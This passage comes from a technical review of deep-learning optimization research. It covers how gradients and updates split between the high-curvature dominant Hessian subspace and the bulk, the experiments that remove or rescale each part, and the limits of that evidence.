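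High alignment alone is therefore not enough to identify its cause. If sharpness is well below the threshold and still rising, the cause is probably noise, and switching to full-batch gradients should remove the alignment. If sharpness is hovering at the threshold, full-batch gradients alone won't remove it. SGD with a large learning rate has both causes, and its alignment is again near 1.

The relevant threshold also depends on the optimizer. Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) first moves the parameters a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it at the original point. Its stability threshold is

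(‖g‖ / 2ρ) · (√(1 + 8ρ/(η‖g‖)) − 1)

With η = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.01, SAM's stability threshold is about 4.4, compared with 200 for GD. Song and colleagues found that SAM's updates became aligned with the dominant subspace when sharpness reached this lower threshold. Comparing sharpness with 2/η, the threshold for GD, would have led to the wrong conclusion that the run was far from instability.

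### Updates under momentum and Adam

Momentum and Adam change the direction of the update, so researchers have to measure it separately from the gradient. For the fully connected network on MNIST, Song and colleagues found that χ₁₀ of the update was between 0.5 and 0.8 for SGD with momentum. For Adam, it was between 0.05 and 0.5 and tended to fall during training. The bulk therefore accounted for 36% to 75% of the squared norm of the momentum update and at least 75% of that of the Adam update.

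*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* describes a similar contrast for movement over many steps. The full-batch gradient aligns strongly with the dominant subspace, but most of the progress comes from the bulk part of the workers' averaged movement between synchronizations.

Alignment gives the direction of an update but not how far the update goes. To capture distance, Song and colleagues defined an effective learning rate for each subspace, where g is the full-dataset gradient at θₜ:

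η_dom = ⟨θₜ − θₜ₊₁, Pₖg⟩ / ‖Pₖg‖²

η_bulk = ⟨θₜ − θₜ₊₁, (I − Pₖ)g⟩ / ‖(I − Pₖ)g‖²

The numerator measures how far the step moves against the gradient within the subspace, and the denominator corrects for the gradient's size there. Plain GD has η_dom = η_bulk = η. A negative value means that the step moves uphill within that subspace. To first order, one step changes the loss by

−η_dom‖Pₖg‖² − η_bulk‖(I − Pₖ)g‖²

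so the two rates show how strongly an optimizer uses the slope available in each subspace. Movement perpendicular to the gradient doesn't count towards either rate.

Song and colleagues averaged both rates over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training. For the transformer and the fully connected network, the learning rate was 0.01 for GD and 0.001 for Adam. For the convolutional network, both learning rates were a tenth of these values. Momentum used β = 0.9.

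| Optimizer | Transformer, SST2: dominant | Transformer, SST2: bulk | Fully connected, MNIST: dominant | Fully connected, MNIST: bulk | Convolutional, CIFAR-10: dominant | Convolutional, CIFAR-10: bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| GD with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 | 0.0012 | 0.1005 | 0.0010 | 0.0101 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 | 0.3317 | 0.4021 | 0.0191 | 0.0289 |
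| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 | 0.0356 | 0.7301 | 0.0046 | 0.0802 |

On the transformer, the bulk rate rises from 0.0100 to 2.6639 down the table, while the dominant rate never exceeds 0.0325. Momentum adds up past gradients with decaying weights. If a component of the gradient stays constant, this sum approaches 1/(1 − β) = 10 times its value, which raises a learning rate of 0.01 to 0.1. The bulk rates measured with momentum are close to this tenfold increase in all three networks. If a component flips sign at every step, the terms mostly cancel, leaving a sum of only 1/(1 + β) ≈ 0.53 times its value. Momentum therefore speeds up movement in directions where the gradient is steady, but not where it oscillates.

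Adam's effect without momentum is less consistent. It favours the bulk by a factor of 14 on the transformer, but by only 1.5 on the convolutional network and 1.2 on the fully connected network, where it raises the dominant rate to 33 times that of GD. Adaptive optimizers therefore do not always have low dominant rates, and in the two image networks most of the separation between the subspaces appears only when Adam has momentum.

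In all three networks, Song and colleagues found that training was faster when the bulk rate was higher, and they propose the bulk rate as a good indicator of training speed. Ranking the optimizers by dominant rate gives a different order. This pattern suggests but can't establish that a higher bulk rate causes faster training.

One reason is that there are few comparisons. Four optimizers can be ranked in only 24 ways, and the three networks are not independent tests because they were all trained with the same four. The optimizers also differ in much more than their bulk rates. Adam, for example, rescales each parameter separately, which changes both the direction and the distance of movement within each subspace.

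Fast training could also be a cause of a high bulk rate rather than a result of it. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so its step length depends little on the gradient's size. If the gradient halves and the running average catches up, the step stays about the same and the effective learning rate doubles. An optimizer that quickly reaches a region with small gradients would then show a high bulk rate partly because it had trained quickly.

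The comparison also depends on the choice of learning rates. On the fully connected network, momentum reaches a bulk rate of about 0.1, but plain GD has the same bulk rate when η = 0.1, and Song and colleagues trained the same network successfully at that setting. Momentum's advantage in the table is partly due to comparing it with GD at the same small η. A causal test would have to change the bulk rate of a single optimizer and hold everything else fixed.

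### The steepest directions under SGD and Adam

The optimizer also affects the eigenvectors that researchers measure alignment against. In *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026) trained a fully connected network with about 90,000 parameters on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They used SGD, SAM and Adam with batches of 128 for 100,000 steps, repeated each run from five starting points, and computed the top three eigenvectors of the full-dataset Hessian about every 100 steps.

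Their displacement measure is the squared distance between an eigenvector at two different times, divided by the number of parameters. Because eigenvectors have length 1, this is equivalent to measuring the cosine of the angle between them. As a baseline, they compared the leading eigenvectors of 100 untrained networks with different random parameters and found an average absolute cosine of 0.052 on MNIST. Two random directions in 90,000 dimensions would give about 0.003, so the leading eigenvectors of networks with the same design are slightly similar even when their parameters are unrelated.

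In all runs, the leading eigenvector turned quickly at first and more slowly later. Under SGD, it kept some resemblance to its earlier directions even after long intervals. Under Adam, the resemblance fell almost to the baseline, and SAM was in between. A single steep direction found early in an Adam run is therefore a poor predictor of the steepest direction later. This doesn't show that Adam's whole dominant subspace moves, since eigenvectors can rotate within a fixed span.

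Marjankowska and colleagues also measured the absolute cosine between each top eigenvector and both the gradient and the update. On MNIST with Adam, the averages were about 0.26 for the gradient and 0.05 for the update. A random direction inside a ten-dimensional subspace also has an average absolute cosine of 0.26 with any one axis, so the measurement agrees well with a gradient lying almost entirely in the dominant subspace. The agreement is only approximate, because alignment was higher for eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues and dropped after about the tenth. Marjankowska and colleagues instead compare 0.26 with an expected value of 1/k = 0.1 and suggest that batch noise explains the difference, but 1/k is the expected squared cosine for a gradient spread over k directions, not the expected absolute cosine.

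They attribute the low alignment of Adam's update mainly to momentum, because the newest gradient has a weight of only 0.1 in the running average. Their calculation leaves out Adam's separate scaling of each parameter. The alignment stayed low at all five learning rates they tried, from 0.0001 to 0.01.

They also compared the leading eigenvector at one moment with the total parameter change over the following steps, which bears on whether steps along steep directions add up. The absolute cosine reached about 0.1 over a single step but shrank over longer intervals, as one would expect if movement along the steepest direction mostly cancels out. Under Adam, the decrease may also reflect the rotation of the eigenvector, so the result is easier to interpret for SGD.

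Under Adam, the leading eigenvector also became concentrated in a few parameters. The inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the fourth powers of a unit vector's entries, equals 1/m for a vector spread evenly over m parameters. It rose to about 0.1 under Adam, equivalent to roughly ten parameters, and settled around 0.0001 under SGD, or roughly 10,000 parameters. Adam can slow movement along a steep direction confined to a few parameters by giving those parameters smaller steps, but Marjankowska and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

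These patterns held for most batch sizes but changed sharply with full-batch training. Every run processed the same total number of examples, so the full-batch runs took only 213 steps. The change could come from removing gradient noise, from measuring a much earlier stage of training, or from both.

### Ranking directions by gradient instead of curvature

The dominant subspace consists of the directions of highest curvature, whether or not the gradient has a large component along them. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (AliAhmad and Shukla, 2026) instead ranks the eigenvectors by the size of the gradient's component along each one. A physics-informed network learns to satisfy a differential equation at a set of sample points. These problems tend to have extremely uneven curvature, and the networks can be small enough that every eigenvector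 can be computed at every step.

Each eigenvector uᵢ gets a score equal to its share of the gradient's squared length:

aᵢ = (gᵀuᵢ)² / ‖g‖²

The scores add up to 1. At each step, the method selects the highest-scoring eigenvectors until their total reaches a threshold τ, such as 0.95. AliAhmad and Shukla applied it to the Poisson, heat, wave and Burgers equations. They used networks with 6,391 parameters for the Burgers equation and 1,981 for the other three.

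For the wave equation, 95% of the squared gradient norm under ordinary full-batch GD lay in a small fraction of the 1,981 Hessian eigenvectors. The gradient was also concentrated in few directions in image classifiers, but here some of those directions had eigenvalues near zero, while others had the largest eigenvalues.

The next experiments restricted each update to the selected eigenvectors. On the wave equation, with a line search that shortened any step that failed to lower the loss enough, the relative solution error was 0.158 for the unrestricted run, 0.192 for the restricted run with τ = 0.95, and 0.170 for the one with τ = 0.99. The Poisson equation experiments used Gauss-Newton steps, which divide by an estimate of the curvature, and ranked the eigenvectors of the Gauss-Newton matrix. Restricting updates to a median of 10 to 16 directions gave solution errors similar to those of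 unrestricted training with a line search. But the restricted runs needed at least 1,300 steps to bring the training loss below 10⁻⁹, compared with 50 to 70 for the unrestricted runs.

A plain GD step always lies along the gradient, so a one-dimensional subspace rebuilt at each step would reproduce GD exactly. This makes the small number of directions less surprising. The more informative results are how few eigenvectors are needed to approximate the gradient direction and where in the spectrum they lie. Neither result implies that the whole training path stays in a small subspace. The evidence comes from single runs of small networks on an unusual kind of problem.

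Ranking by gradient size fails in the same situation where ordinary alignment is misleading. With a fixed learning rate of 0.01 on the wave equation, the loss spiked near step 5,000. Afterwards, the steepest eigenvector alone held enough of the gradient to meet the threshold, and the restricted run made little further progress. AliAhmad and Shukla examined this collapse in longer runs of a 921-parameter network, where every run with a threshold τ of 0.9999 or lower stalled. Only thresholds of 0.99999 and 0.999999 kept pace with unrestricted training, and they required about 400 to 700 of the 921 directions during the main phase of training.

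At τ = 0.9999, the discarded part of the gradient is at most 1% as long as the whole gradient, yet training could not continue without it. Batch noise also seems to distort the selection. On the Burgers equation, when the noisy batch gradient was used to choose the directions, at least 94% of the selections were among the 50 steepest eigenvectors, and the training loss levelled off at 1,000 to 10,000 times that of unrestricted runs. Using the full-dataset gradient with τ = 0.9999 closed most of this gap, but in a third to a half of the steps the method fell back on every eigenvector it could compute reliably.

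## Experiments that remove one part of the update

Alignment measurements give the direction of the gradient, but they can't show which part of it is necessary for training. A more direct test is to remove one part from every update and see whether the loss keeps falling.

### The projection experiment

Song and colleagues ran this test on their three small problems: the fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, the convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and the transformer on 1,000 SST2 sentences. They kept the same small learning rates and used batches of 50 and squared-error loss.

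Each run began with ordinary SGD. At every step, Song and colleagues computed the length ratio χₖ of the full-dataset gradient and updated a running average of it, with a smoothing factor of 0.9. Once the average passed 0.95, they replaced SGD with one of two projected versions:

Dom-SGD: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηPₖgₜ

Bulk-SGD: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(I − Pₖ)gₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient on the current batch. Dom-SGD recomputed the dominant subspace at every step, so an outdated projector cannot explain its results. The comparison was an ordinary SGD run from the same initial parameters.

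To first order, when χₖ is 0.95, a small Dom-SGD step should reduce the loss about 90% (0.95²) as much as an SGD step, and a Bulk-SGD step only about 10% as much.

On all three problems, the loss stopped falling under Dom-SGD and slowly rose in the long run. Bulk-SGD reduced the loss as effectively as SGD did. The switch from SGD came at only about 53% training accuracy for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so Dom-SGD's failure is not limited to the end of training.

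The first-order argument fails because it ignores the loss added by batch noise, which the dominant part of the gradient mostly corrects. Deng and colleagues prove that on a quadratic loss whose curvature is sufficiently uneven across directions, with noisy gradients, a dominant step raises the expected loss and a bulk step lowers it for a range of step sizes. This can explain a small rise in loss after the switch. On a fixed quadratic with constant noise, the rise would level off, so a longer rise would need another cause, such as the parameters drifting slowly as the dominant subspace rotates.

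Song and colleagues also measured how far the parameters moved from the switch point. Under Dom-SGD, they stayed close to it and the distance levelled off. Under SGD and Bulk-SGD, the distance grew much faster, at similar rates for both. These results fit a valley-shaped loss landscape in which Dom-SGD can move only up and down the steep walls, while Bulk-SGD moves along the gently sloping floor.

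In a preliminary test on the full MNIST training set, accuracy on unseen digits followed the same pattern as the training loss. It rose under Bulk-SGD much as it did under SGD, but stopped improving under Dom-SGD.

The success of Bulk-SGD is slightly less surprising than the alignment of 0.95 suggests, because that figure is for the full-dataset gradient. The projector acts on the batch gradient, which also contains noise in the bulk directions, so the share of each step that Bulk-SGD discards may differ from 90%.

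### Repeats with other losses, networks and optimizers

Song and colleagues repeated the experiment in many other settings, although they usually tested only the dominant half.

| Training method | Networks | Learning rates | Dominant part only | Bulk part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, squared error | fully connected, convolutional, transformer | 0.01, 0.001, 0.001 | loss stops falling, then creeps up | as effective as SGD |
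| SGD, cross-entropy | same three | 0.1, 0.001, 0.001 | loss stops falling | not reported |
| SGD, squared error | VGG11, ResNet-8 | 0.01 | loss stops falling | not reported |
| Full-batch GD, small steps | same three | 0.01, 0.001, 0.001 | loss stops falling | not reported |
| Full-batch GD, edge of stability | same three | 0.1, 0.01, 0.005 | loss stops falling | as effective as GD (fully connected network) |
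| SGD, large steps | same three | 0.1, 0.01, 0.005 | loss rises | not reported |
| SAM | fully connected | 0.01 | loss stops falling | loss keeps falling |
| SGD with momentum | fully connected | 0.01 | loss stops falling | not reported |
| Adam | fully connected | 0.001 | loss stops falling | not reported |

The repeat with small-step GD is less informative than the others. Its gradient has almost no dominant part, so projecting onto the dominant subspace leaves almost nothing to move the parameters, and the distance they travelled after the switch was close to zero. This confirms that small-step GD had already converged in the steep directions, but any method that removes nearly the whole gradient would also have stalled.

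The test at the edge of stability is more demanding because the full-batch gradient there lies almost entirely in the dominant subspace. When Song and colleagues switched the fully connected network to bulk-only updates at step 2,500, the small bulk part still trained it as effectively as the whole gradient. Full-batch gradients have no batch noise, so the dominant part's failure to train the network doesn't depend on that noise.

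The tests with momentum and Adam are weaker evidence. Most of Adam's update lay in the bulk, so it is unsurprising that training stalled without that part. Removing the dominant part from Adam's updates would test the other half of the claim, but the published comparison includes only the version that keeps the dominant part and removes the bulk.

Zhou and colleagues independently repeated both halves of the SGD experiment on a two-layer transformer with 2 million parameters, using SST2 and k = 2. Again, the loss stopped falling with dominant updates and continued to fall with bulk updates.

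### When the switch happens

Waiting until alignment passes 0.95 excludes the first steps of training, when the dominant subspace might matter most. Zakarin and Singh examined this period by saving checkpoints along an SGD run and continuing from each one with Dom-SGD or Bulk-SGD. They used a three-layer fully connected network with 100 units per hidden layer, trained on 5,000 MNIST digits.

When training switched to Dom-SGD at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50 and then levelled off. Bulk-SGD was slower than usual during this early phase. At later switch points, the results matched the original experiment. Movement along the dominant directions therefore helps at the start of training but soon stops helping.

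The quadratic with curvatures 1000 and 1 behaves similarly. By the time noise keeps the gradient aligned with the steep direction, the optimizer has already removed most of the loss it can remove along that direction.

The analogy does not hold for Bulk-SGD. On the quadratic, a run that never moved along the steep direction would keep nearly all of its initial loss. But in the network, Zakarin and Singh found that Bulk-SGD reached a lower final training loss than SGD from most switch points, and the lowest losses came from switching at steps 0, 10, 20 or 30. One likely reason is that the network's Hessian changes quickly at first, so a direction that starts in the dominant subspace can soon leave it, and Bulk-SGD can then reduce the loss along it. Another likely reason is that the dominant part of the gradient is small at the start, so removing it does little harm.

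A slow start also matters little over a long run. With 5,000 examples and batches of 50, the standard 200 passes through the data take about 20,000 steps, so even 50 wasted steps would be only 0.25% of the total.

Bulk-SGD's loss curves were also smoother than SGD's, as one would expect if batch noise along the steep directions causes much of the step-to-step variation in the loss. A displacement of 0.01 changes the loss by 0.05 along a direction of curvature 1000, but by only 0.00005 along one of curvature 1.

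### Sharpness without the dominant part

The smoother loss curves seem to support the view that the dominant part only gets in the way. The measurements of sharpness point to a second role. In the fully connected network trained with small steps, Song and colleagues found that Dom-SGD lowered the sharpness, while Bulk-SGD raised it faster than SGD did. If the effects of the two parts roughly add up, then

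Δλ_SGD ≈ Δλ_dom + Δλ_bulk

where each Δλ is the change in sharpness that comes from that part of the update. Since Δλ_dom is negative, leaving it out makes the sharpness grow faster.

Song and colleagues suggest that the dominant part of SGD is mainly an effect of noise, while the bulk part behaves more like gradient flow. But removing the dominant part also raised sharpness when there was no batch noise. After full-batch GD with η = 0.1 had reached the edge of stability, switching to the bulk part alone pushed the sharpness above 20, the threshold that had previously limited it. Under SAM, the sharpness likewise rose above that optimizer's threshold.

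Training can continue above the usual threshold because the projected updates no longer move along the steepest directions. On a quadratic, the stability condition then applies only to the largest eigenvalue left in the bulk:

λₖ₊₁ < 2/η

Removing the dominant part therefore gives training more room, but only while the curvature of the bulk stays below the threshold.

Zakarin and Singh used larger learning rates and trained with Bulk-SGD from the first step. For a network with k = 20, they tracked the 21 leading Hessian eigenvalues, which are the 20 dominant ones and the largest in the bulk. These eigenvalues rose and then levelled off under SGD, but kept climbing across the spectrum under Bulk-SGD. The loss also often spiked or diverged early in Bulk-SGD training. This happened with different architectures and activation functions, and with both squared error and cross-entropy.

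The gradient also grew during Bulk-SGD, whereas it usually shrinks during SGD. Zakarin and Singh suggest that rising sharpness may explain this growth. Bulk-SGD never corrects displacements along the dominant directions, so the gradient there grows with the curvature even if the displacements stay the same.

They also measured the test accuracy of networks trained entirely with Bulk-SGD. The accuracies are low because the networks were trained on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They estimated the Hessian on a separate set of examples, and the ranges below cover set sizes of 200, 500 and 5,000 for the fully connected network, and 200 and 500 for the convolutional one.

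| Network | η | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 39.5–39.6% | 38.0–39.1% | 38.6–39.0% | 37.6–38.4% | 39.7% |
| Fully connected | 0.05 | 39.4–39.6% | 35.1–39.0% | 29.0–38.4% | 18.1–35.9% | 39.7% |
| Fully connected | 0.1 | 30.5–41.1% | 39.7–40.7% | 29.7–40.0% | 19.9–32.5% | 40.8% |
| Convolutional | 0.001 | 41.6–41.7% | 39.4–40.7% | 42.3–42.4% | 42.2–42.3% | 42.0% |
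| Convolutional | 0.01 | 54.4% | 34.6–37.8% | 53.5–53.9% | 52.8–54.2% | 54.8% |

At the smallest learning rates, Bulk-SGD was usually within about two percentage points of SGD. At larger ones, the fully connected network sometimes did much worse with Bulk-SGD, especially with k = 20. If the dominant directions only limited the step size, a larger k should make training more stable, because removing more of these directions leaves a flatter bulk at any given point. The opposite result suggests that movement along them also limits curvature, and that removing 20 of them weakens this effect more than removing one.

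Errors in estimating the dominant subspace may also contribute. Zakarin and Singh recomputed the projector only every ten steps in these runs. If a direction has curvature 50 and η is 0.1, each ordinary GD step multiplies the displacement along it by −4. If the outdated projector removed none of the update along that direction for ten steps, the displacement would grow about a millionfold. Failing to remove even a small part of the update could therefore cause instability once the sharpness is far above 2/η.

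The accuracies partly fit this explanation. Seven of the 36 fully connected runs scored below 31%, and all seven used only 200 or 500 examples to estimate the Hessian. Zakarin and Singh, however, report that the number of examples had little observable effect, and that updating the projector as rarely as every 100 steps had a negligible effect on learning. Those conclusions may hold only while training is stable. Estimation errors cannot be the full explanation, because Song and colleagues also saw sharpness rise under bulk-only updates.

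The convolutional network did badly at η = 0.01 only when k was 5. A possible reason is that k = 5 splits the group of about nine steep directions that Liao and Kyrillidis found in ten-class networks, which makes the subspace especially likely to go out of date between updates. This explanation is a guess, because there is only one accuracy per setting and no measure of variation between runs.

The different learning rates help explain why the two sets of experiments gave different results. Song and colleagues trained their fully connected network with η = 0.01, which gives a stability threshold of 200, and its sharpness was still far below that at the end of the Bulk-SGD run. Their finding that Bulk-SGD matches SGD therefore applies to a period before the growing curvature could cause much harm. Zakarin and Singh's runs at larger learning rates reached the point where the curvature could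 cause such harm.

### Several workers in parallel

*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* extends the removal experiment to training with several workers. In each round, four workers start from the same parameters, take five SGD steps each on their own data, and then average their parameters. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer were each trained on 5,000 examples. Training lasted 2,000 rounds (10,000 local steps), with a batch size of 50 per worker and a learning rate of 0.05 for the fully connected network and 0.005 for the other two.

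Experiments with Local SGD left the workers' individual steps unchanged and projected only their average movement over each round onto the dominant or bulk subspace. With only the dominant part, the loss levelled off or diverged. With only the bulk part, the loss stayed close to that of ordinary Local SGD and sometimes fell slightly faster.

This intervention is milder than Bulk-SGD because workers can still move along the dominant directions during each round. The curvature in those directions therefore affects their later gradients, even though averaging then removes the movement. The result supports the claim that lasting progress comes from movement in the bulk, but it doesn't show what would happen if workers never moved along the dominant directions.

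The workers also provide a way to find the steep directions without computing the Hessian. Let d be the difference between one worker's parameters and the average over all workers. Over a single step it changes approximately as

dₜ ≈ (I − ηH)dₜ₋₁ − ηζₜ

where ζₜ is the difference between that worker's gradient noise and the average noise. The gradient common to all workers cancels. After τ steps, the variance of d along an eigenvector with curvature λ is about

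η²(1 − 1/M)σ² · Σ_q (1 − ηλ)^(2q), with q running from 0 to τ − 1

where M is the number of workers and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along that eigenvector.

For ηλ between 0 and 1, the sum shrinks as λ increases, because the gradient pulls the workers back together. So the workers disagree more along steep directions only if the noise there is strong enough. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* relies on earlier measurements in which σ² grew roughly in proportion to λ for squared error, and faster than that for cross-entropy.

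For example, suppose η = 0.05, τ = 5 and two directions have curvatures 10 and 0.1. If σ² is proportional to λ, the noise variance is 100 times larger along the steeper direction. The sum is about 1.33 for the steeper direction and 4.90 for the flatter one, so the variance of the workers' disagreement is about 27 times larger along the steeper direction.

To estimate the dominant subspace, the researchers kept a list of recent differences between each worker and the average. Each round added three vectors, because the four differences sum to zero and the fourth can be computed from the others. The researchers then removed the full-batch gradient's component in the span of these vectors and measured how much of the gradient's true dominant part disappeared. Lists of 12 to 48 vectors captured a substantial share of the dominant part in the two image networks, and longer lists captured more.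 For the transformer, where k = 2, even short lists captured most of it.

More frequent averaging improved the estimate in the image networks. Averaging every two steps with 24 vectors worked about as well as averaging every five steps with 48. A likely reason is that the Hessian changes less during a shorter round.

This estimate needs no Hessian-vector products, but it is not a precise substitute for Pₖ. The measure of success counts only how much of the dominant part the method removes, not how much of the bulk it also removes. A list of 48 vectors can span 48 directions, and if the dominant subspace has ten dimensions, at least 38 of those directions must lie partly or wholly in the bulk. This imprecision is probably acceptable when the aim is to reduce movement along steep directions, but it would make it harder to test exactly which directions are necessary for training.

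### Other small subspaces

Some experiments have successfully trained networks in very small subspaces, which seems to contradict the failure of Dom-SGD. In *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-8 with 78,330 parameters on CIFAR-10 and saved its parameters after each of the first 30 epochs. They applied principal component analysis to the saved parameters and found that five directions accounted for more than 90% of the variance.

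Training then restarted from the initial parameters, with movement allowed only within a fixed 15-dimensional subspace built from these directions. The network reached 85.2% accuracy on unseen images, compared with 83.8% when all its parameters were trained. Earlier methods based on random directions had reached 58.4% and 70.3%, despite using 7,982 dimensions.

The subspace that Li and colleagues find by principal component analysis can be almost perpendicular to the dominant subspace, although they say their result agrees with Gur-Ari and colleagues' finding that gradients lie mostly in the dominant subspace. Principal component analysis finds directions of large total movement, while the dominant subspace contains directions of high curvature. Song and colleagues point out that on the quadratic with curvatures 1000 and 1, the first principal component of SGD's path lies close to the flat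 direction, which is the bulk.

The 15-dimensional subspace also contains information from a previous training run. The result therefore shows that a few well-chosen directions can be enough once the path is known, but not that an optimizer could have found them from the curvature at the start.

A second apparent contradiction comes from a different use of the word "bulk". *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) studied how small changes in a network's initial parameters affect its final ones, using the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones. Its singular values show whether training magnifies a small initial change, shrinks it or leaves it the same size.

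Belrose and Scherlis trained a network with 4,810 parameters to classify small images of digits. About 3,000 directions had singular values extremely close to 1, and they call these directions the bulk. Changes to the initial parameters along these directions remained almost the same after training and had virtually no effect on the network's predictions for ordinary test images. When they restricted training to this kind of bulk, the network made no progress unless they enlarged the subspace to about 4,000 dimensions. Training only in the remaining directions worked essentially as well as ordinary training.

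The Jacobian bulk and the Hessian bulk contain different directions, so this result need not conflict with the one for Bulk-SGD. On a quadratic, gradient flow for a time t multiplies an initial displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by e^(−λt). A direction belongs to the Jacobian bulk only if this factor is close to 1, so that training barely moves the parameters along it. At t = 2, the factor is practically 0 for a curvature of 1000 and about 0.14 for a curvature of 1. Neither direction is in the Jacobian bulk, although the second is in the Hessian bulk.

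Counting dimensions also shows that the results are compatible. With k = 10, the Hessian bulk of this network has 4,800 dimensions. Training succeeds in the directions outside the Jacobian bulk, which span about 1,810 dimensions, and at least 1,800 of these must lie within the Hessian bulk. Training can therefore fail in what Belrose and Scherlis call the bulk and still make most of its progress in the Hessian bulk.

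### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all the removal experiments used small networks and at most 5,000 training examples, mainly because the projections require so much computation. With 5,000 examples and batches of 50, one Hessian-vector product over the training set uses 100 times as many examples as an SGD step. Finding ten eigenvectors takes at least ten such products, so each projected step needs more than 1,000 times as much data processing as the step it replaces. Zhou and colleagues consider the standard Lanczos method too computationally demanding for large models and replace it with an estimate that takes less computation.

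Small datasets may also affect the result. These networks see the same examples many times, whereas a large language model may see most of its training text only once. The removal experiments therefore provide little direct evidence about whether exact bulk-only training would be as fast as normal training at the scale of large language models.

Researchers also fixed k in advance, usually at the number of classes. For a ten-class network, the bulk then includes the eleventh and twelfth steepest directions along with hundreds of thousands of nearly flat ones. Zakarin and Singh varied k, but only up to 20. Their success with Bulk-SGD at small learning rates shows that training can work without the steepest few directions. To find out whether progress comes from moderately curved directions or from the flattest ones, researchers would need to remove many more directions.

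## Experiments that rescale the two parts separately

Removing one part of the update sets its learning rate to zero. But the claim that the dominant part governs stability and the bulk part governs speed is about amounts. If it is right, a moderately larger bulk part should make training faster, and a moderately larger dominant part should make it less stable. A direct test gives each part its own learning rate:

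θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(αPₖ + γ(I − Pₖ))gₜ

Here α multiplies the dominant part and γ multiplies the bulk part. Setting both to 1 gives ordinary SGD, and setting α = 0 and γ = 1 gives Bulk-SGD. With full-batch gradients, the effective learning rates in the dominant and bulk subspaces are αη and γη. Raising γ therefore raises the bulk rate without changing the dominant rate or the optimizer. We can't isolate the bulk rate this way by comparing GD with Adam.

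The test is also demanding because the first-order argument predicts the opposite result. At an alignment χₖ of 0.95, tripling α should make each step reduce the loss 2.8 times as much, while tripling γ should increase the reduction by only about 20%.

### The sweep on a small transformer

Zhou and colleagues ran this test on the SST2 transformer from their removal experiment, with cross-entropy loss and k = 2. They used SGD with η = 0.03 and batches of 200, and began scaling the two parts after 4,000 ordinary steps. They tried 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 for each factor, changing one factor at a time, and added one run with both factors at 3. Each run stopped when the network classified 99% of its training sentences correctly.

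Changing α over this thirtyfold range hardly altered how fast the loss fell, but loss spikes became larger and more frequent as α increased. Changing γ had a marked effect on speed, and training with γ = 3 was much faster than the baseline. Tripling both factors, which is the same as tripling η, made training diverge.

The last run rules out a low baseline learning rate as the explanation for the speedup. If the rate had merely been too low, tripling the whole update should have worked at least as well as tripling only the bulk part. Step length doesn't explain the speedup either, because at χₖ = 0.95, tripling the bulk multiplier γ makes the update only 33% longer, whereas tripling the dominant multiplier α makes it 187% longer.

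These results support both parts of the claim, but only for one small network and one stretch of training. The scaling began at step 4,000, so the sweep doesn't test whether α affects speed in the first few dozen steps, when Dom-SGD still makes progress. The reported results also include only the training loss, so we can't tell what happened to the sharpness at small α, where the loss curves are smooth.

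### Two stability limits

For plain GD on a quadratic, scaling the two parts gives each subspace its own stability threshold. The update multiplies the displacement along a dominant eigenvector by 1 − αηλᵢ and along a bulk eigenvector by 1 − γηλᵢ. Training is stable if

λ₁ < 2/(αη) and λₖ₊₁ < 2/(γη)

where λₖ₊₁ is again the largest eigenvalue in the bulk. At η = 0.03, the limits for the main runs in the sweep are as follows.

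| α | γ | Limit on dominant curvature | Limit on bulk curvature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67 | 67 | baseline |
| 0.1 | 1 | 667 | 67 | similar speed, smoother loss |
| 3 | 1 | 22 | 67 | similar speed, more and larger spikes |
| 1 | 3 | 67 | 22 | much faster |
| 3 | 3 | 22 | 22 | diverges |

The limits for SGD are somewhat lower because of batch noise, but the pattern is the same. Amplifying the bulk is safe only if its largest eigenvalue, λₖ₊₁, is small enough. With α = 0.5 and γ = 4, which Zhou and colleagues use in later experiments, the dominant limit is 4/η and the bulk limit is 0.5/η. If the sharpness is at the ordinary threshold of 2/η when the scaling begins, λₖ₊₁ must be less than a quarter of λ₁. If the sharpness then climbs to its new limit, λₖ₊₁ must be less than an eighth of λ₁.

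A quadratic with curvatures 1000, 100 and 1 shows how the largest curvature in the bulk limits γ. With k = 1, η = 0.001 and γ = 1, the flattest coordinate takes about 1,000 steps to fall by a factor of e. With γ = 10, it takes about 100. Above γ = 20, the direction with curvature 100 becomes unstable, because it is also in the bulk. Raising k to 2 would remove this limit but require tracking another eigenvector.

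A narrow gap is also risky because directions can move between the two subspaces. Suppose a direction has curvature 1/η, and again α = 0.5 and γ = 4. Each step halves the displacement along this direction while it is in the dominant subspace, but multiplies the displacement by −3 if the direction moves into the bulk. Over ten steps, the displacement would then grow by a factor of about 59,000. Zhou and colleagues recompute the projector every ten steps by default, so the displacement along a misclassified direction could grow greatly before the next update.

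These calculations assume fixed curvature, but the sweep suggests that the curvature changed. On a fixed quadratic, the two stability conditions are independent, so if α = 3 and γ = 3 are each stable alone, they must also be stable together. In the transformer, neither change alone stopped training, but together they made it diverge. Faster movement through the bulk may have raised the sharpness more quickly while the larger α lowered the limit on it. Or the spikes at α = 3 may have been brief instabilities from which training could recover only while the bulk steps were small.

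### How curvature responds to damping

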